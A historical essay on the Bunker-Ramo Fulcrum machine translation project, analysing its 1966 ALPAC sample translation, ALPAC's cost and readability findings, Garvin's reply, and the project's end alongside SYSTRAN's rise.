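The Bunker-Ramo program's output was understandable but slow to read. In 1966 ALPAC printed three paragraphs of the program's translation of a Russian article on space biology, beside translations of the same article by three other systems. The committee called the samples typical of what the four systems had produced since November 1964. The Bunker-Ramo program was almost certainly Fulcrum I, because Fulcrum II was not yet running.

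### The space biology sample

The other three systems were FTD's, which used IBM's glass-disk dictionary; Georgetown's, which the European atomic energy organisation Euratom ran at Ispra in Italy; and one from Computer Concepts, a company in Los Angeles. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, pointed out that only the FTD and Euratom systems were in regular operation. The other two were experimental prototypes, a fact the committee did not mention.

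The article's first paragraph reports that short orbital flights below the Earth's radiation belts are safe when the sun is quiet. The four versions of it treat difficult words differently:

| System | Words with slashed alternatives | Words left in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker-Ramo | 20 | 0 |
| Computer Concepts | 0 | 7 |
| FTD | 2 | 0 |
| Euratom | 0 | 4 |

The Bunker-Ramo paragraph is about 90 words long if each set of alternatives counts as one word. The program printed a total of 54 alternatives for 20 of those words. One phrase reads "radiation belts/regions/flanges of earth/land/soil". The reader has to choose one of three words twice, which gives nine combinations, and only "radiation belts of earth" suits an article on space flight. A biologist could do this quickly. But the words just before the phrase are "of lower/below than", where the reader must choose "below" and also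 ignore "of" and "than".

In about half of the 20 cases, the options are near-synonyms, such as "received" and "obtained". The team could have made the page easier to read by deleting one of them from the dictionary. The other cases required choosing between different meanings.

Printing the alternatives had one advantage over the FTD program's usual practice of printing a single option, which gave the reader no warning when the choice was bad. The FTD program translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and serotonin as "gray-fineness". The Bunker-Ramo version has "cells" and "serotonin", and offers both "tissues" and "cloth".

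The Bunker-Ramo program also handled some of the grammar better. The FTD version kept the Russian word order in "were used mammals", while the Bunker-Ramo and Computer Concepts programs moved the noun in front of the verb. But the Bunker-Ramo program failed on a sentence that should have begun "The doses of radiation that astronauts received", which it began "Received/obtained by astronauts of the dosage".

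ALPAC did not print the Russian, but the noun was almost certainly *dozy*, which can mean either "of the dose" or "doses". The program chose the first reading, which left the plural verb without a subject. The FTD and Euratom programs made the same mistake. Comparing the grammar codes of the noun and the participle "received" should have ruled out the wrong reading, so the program probably failed to connect the two words across "by astronauts". Garvin designed Fulcrum II's revision procedure to catch such errors.

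### Was the output "almost acceptable"?

In 1980 Garvin wrote that Fulcrum I had produced sample translations "judged of almost acceptable quality". He did not name the judges, the texts or the standard, and the judges may never have seen the space biology article.

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, described nine levels of intelligibility in ALPAC's report, which allow a rough comparison. The Bunker-Ramo sample seems to belong at level 5 or 6. At level 6 the reader grasps the general idea almost at once, despite faults such as alternative expressions, and post-editing could leave the text "in nearly acceptable form". At level 5 the reader needs considerable study to get the general idea. "Almost acceptable" would therefore be a fair description of the sample after post-editing, but a generous one of the unedited output.

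Carroll tested the scale on three human and three machine translations of a Russian book on cybernetics. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian gave the human translations average scores between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones. Hutchins presumed that the machine translations came from the same systems as the printed samples, but ALPAC did not name the systems, so none of these scores can be attributed to Bunker-Ramo.

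Hutchins also objected that the systems in the samples had worked on unprepared text, without updates to their dictionaries. This objection may not apply to Bunker-Ramo. Its program translated "chlorella", "tradescantia" and "serotonin", and left only one garbled piece of Russian in three paragraphs, whereas the Computer Concepts program left more than 30 words in Russian. Either the Bunker-Ramo dictionary had grown a great deal since the Goldwater sentence of 1963, or somebody had added the article's vocabulary.

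Hutchins's other objection is stronger. ALPAC invited readers to compare the samples with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which were easier to read, but Garvin and his colleagues had built the 1954 system for those sentences. The committee acknowledged that such results on selected text were "deceptively encouraging", so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the field had gone backwards.

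### ALPAC's verdict

ALPAC defined machine translation strictly as producing useful text without human editing. By that definition, it concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". It thought quick success very unlikely, but did not call the goal impossible.

The committee's best evidence on how people coped with the output was a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. The test used the FTD system, not Bunker-Ramo's. It compared raw output, meaning output that nobody had edited, and post-edited output with human translations of the same Russian documents:

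| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Post-editing removed more than half of the loss in comprehension in physics but almost none in the earth sciences, although it made the earth science text quicker to read. These figures do not apply directly to Bunker-Ramo, whose readers would have had more choices to make but fewer hidden errors.

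ALPAC's judgement also depended on demand. The committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if there were "some pressing need for machine translation", but it found none. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that hired part-time translators, had about 4,000 of them under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. The committee had met no intelligence organisation that was asking for more money for human translation.

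This is good evidence that translators were available, but weaker evidence that readers had everything they needed. Nine information centres, most of them probably governmental, told the committee that a lack of translators had limited their work, and seven blamed a lack of authorised posts. ALPAC reasonably replied that this was a budget problem, not a reason for research on machine translation. Still, a cheap enough machine might have helped an office that could not hire.

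FTD's machine was too expensive. Its post-edited translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overhead and equipment, and took an average of 109 days. The Joint Publications Research Service charged the equivalent of $21.60 and promised 50 pages in 15 days.

Raw output cost only $7.63 per 1,000 words, but readers lost time on it. ALPAC estimated the saving per 1,000 words, S, with this equation:

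S = C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>M</sub> − WN(T<sub>M</sub> − T<sub>H</sub>)

Here C<sub>H</sub> and C<sub>M</sub> are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost to the employer, and N is the number of readers. T<sub>H</sub> and T<sub>M</sub> are the hours each reader needs for 1,000 words of human and machine translation. ALPAC put W at $10, T<sub>H</sub> at 0.08 and T<sub>M</sub> at 0.16. Each reader of the machine translation therefore lost 80 cents' worth of time, and with 18 or more readers this loss exceeded the $13.97 saved on translation. One agency normally distributed 175 copies.

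The result is sensitive to the reading times. ALPAC assumed, based on Carroll's experiment, that raw output took twice as long to read. If it had used the 21 percent figure from the reading test, the break-even point would have risen to between 65 and 85 readers. Raw output would still have lost money on 175 copies if somebody read every copy in full. But it could have saved money on a document with a few specialist readers, provided they could tolerate the loss of comprehension.

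### Garvin's reply

Garvin replied to ALPAC in April 1967, in the article that contained his forecast for Fulcrum II. He accepted its low opinion of the "brute-force" systems, but objected that the committee had judged the whole field by them and had taken its view of the future from the "perfectionists". He thought it had given too little attention to the "reasonable middle ground", where he placed the fulcrum approach.

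Garvin was right that most of the measurements concerned FTD, whose glass-disk dictionary was his main example of brute force. They included the reading test and the detailed figures on costs and delays. But ALPAC did consider the middle ground. Hutchins notes that Garvin and Mersel gave evidence to the committee, and Bunker-Ramo's sample is the first of the four in its report. Garvin's reply does not mention the sample.

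The sample supports Garvin's case on grammar more than on vocabulary. Fulcrum II might well have corrected the sentence about doses of radiation, because the missing subject would have revealed the error. But most of the slashed alternatives came from words with several possible translations. Garvin's method helped much less with those words, and he never explained how Fulcrum II would remove enough of the alternatives to produce acceptable text.

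His charge of perfectionism is partly fair. ALPAC wanted the government to support linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translations from it. John Pierce, the committee's chairman, later proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on such research at four or five centres. Garvin believed researchers would discover what they needed to know about a language only by building and correcting a translation program. But Pierce also warned that small-scale experiments had proved "seriously deceptive" and that research needed grammars and dictionaries of a realistic size. Garvin had made much the same objection to systems with separate grammar tables.

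### The end of the project

The project ended in 1967 for lack of funds, according to Garvin's 1980 retrospective. He had recently returned from a machine translation conference in Yerevan, in the Soviet Union, which he remembered as exhilarating. His team members moved to other work.

Accounts differ on how complete Fulcrum II was. Montgomery recalled that the team had finished the design and part of the implementation when ALPAC's report appeared in November 1966. Garvin remembered that the design was ready for programming but had never run on a computer. The two accounts are compatible if the team had written some routines but had not assembled them into a working program.

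Montgomery blamed the project's end on the report's effect on funding. The report probably contributed, since the project ended within about a year of its publication, but funding was already shrinking. According to ALPAC, Air Force spending on machine translation research fell from $2,045,000 in fiscal year 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. Hutchins records that other American projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

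### Did Bunker-Ramo compete with SYSTRAN?

The Air Force kept using machine translation but replaced the system at FTD with SYSTRAN, a Russian–English program by Peter Toma, a Hungarian-born programmer who had worked at Georgetown. Khlyustova's *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish* says that SYSTRAN beat IBM and Bunker-Ramo in an Air Force competition in 1969.

The story appears to come from Toma. In *Systran's Contribution to Mankind* (1986), he recalled that the Air Force invited open bids after its problems with the glass-disk machines, and that he beat IBM and Bunker-Ramo. He did not date the bidding, but he placed it after a German research body backed him in 1965 and before he tested SYSTRAN on a computer in Bonn in the autumn of 1968. The 1969 date for the competition is therefore probably wrong.

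Toma's account is the only evidence that Bunker-Ramo took part, and as the winner he was not a neutral witness. He did not describe the company's bid, which may or may not have been based on Garvin's work, so his account does not show that SYSTRAN beat the fulcrum method in a test.

The evidence is better for what the Air Force used afterwards. In *My First 30 Years with MT*, Toma (1997) dated SYSTRAN's installation at FTD to January 1969 and said that it ran ten times as fast as IBM's machine and translated much better. Hutchins gives the year of installation as 1970 in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*. *Machine Translation at NAIC* (Bostad, 1995), an Air Force account, confirms that FTD was known as a user of SYSTRAN's Russian translation during the Cold War. Toma, Kozilik and Perwin record in *Optimization of SYSTRAN System* that RADC, which had paid for much of Garvin's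 research, was also paying for improvements to SYSTRAN from October 1970.

FTD came to rely less on post-editing. According to Robert Wallace, who monitored SYSTRAN for FTD, nearly half of 15 million translated words had gone out without it (reported in Toma 1976). Under ALPAC's definition, those translations counted as machine translation if their readers found them useful. Wallace's figure suggests that many readers accepted unedited output, though it does not measure how well they understood it.

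Toma had also designed the Computer Concepts system, which left seven Russian words in the first paragraph of ALPAC's sample. He later complained that somebody had obtained its output "surreptitiously" while he was abroad. Within about five years of that sample, the Air Force was using his next system, which he had designed from scratch for a new line of IBM computers. The prototype's poor sample was evidently a weak guide to what Toma could build later. This is a reason not to judge Fulcrum II by the output of Fulcrum I, though it leaves open whether Fulcrum II would have worked.

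### Garvin's later views

By 1971 Garvin was at the State University of New York at Buffalo and had become less confident about practical systems. He wrote of maintaining future systems "if indeed such systems will ever become practical". He still defended the research as one of the few conclusive ways to test linguists' findings about a language.

He also argued that the quality a translation needed depended on how badly the user needed it. Readers might scan many machine translations and then order careful human translations of the few documents that mattered. This was close to Mersel's 1960 target. Because nobody would read most of the raw output closely, it also avoided ALPAC's objection that such output wasted readers' time. But Garvin added that people had used the speed of machine translation as an excuse to keep bad systems running.

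Garvin reported that most observers considered typing the Russian text the greatest practical handicap, but ALPAC had found that input accounted for only 11 percent of FTD's costs. The two views are easier to reconcile if post-edited translations are separated from raw ones. Post-editing and preparing the final pages made up most of the cost of FTD's finished translations. For raw output, typing cost $4.09 of the $7.63, so a machine that could read print would have made the scanning service Garvin had in mind much cheaper.

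In 1980 Garvin still supported the fulcrum approach. He conceded that Fulcrum II could be judged only as an idea, but said in its favour that no other approach had produced output "worth bragging about". This was a harsh judgement on SYSTRAN, which he did not mention. The Air Force had by then been using SYSTRAN for about a decade, and the European Commission had adopted it in 1976.

By 2014, according to Hutchins's short history of machine translation, very few researchers still relied only on grammatical rules, and most used statistics drawn from large collections of text. Neural networks trained on such collections have since replaced statistical systems in most uses. The history was last revised before that change, so it doesn't cover how well current systems translate between Russian and English.
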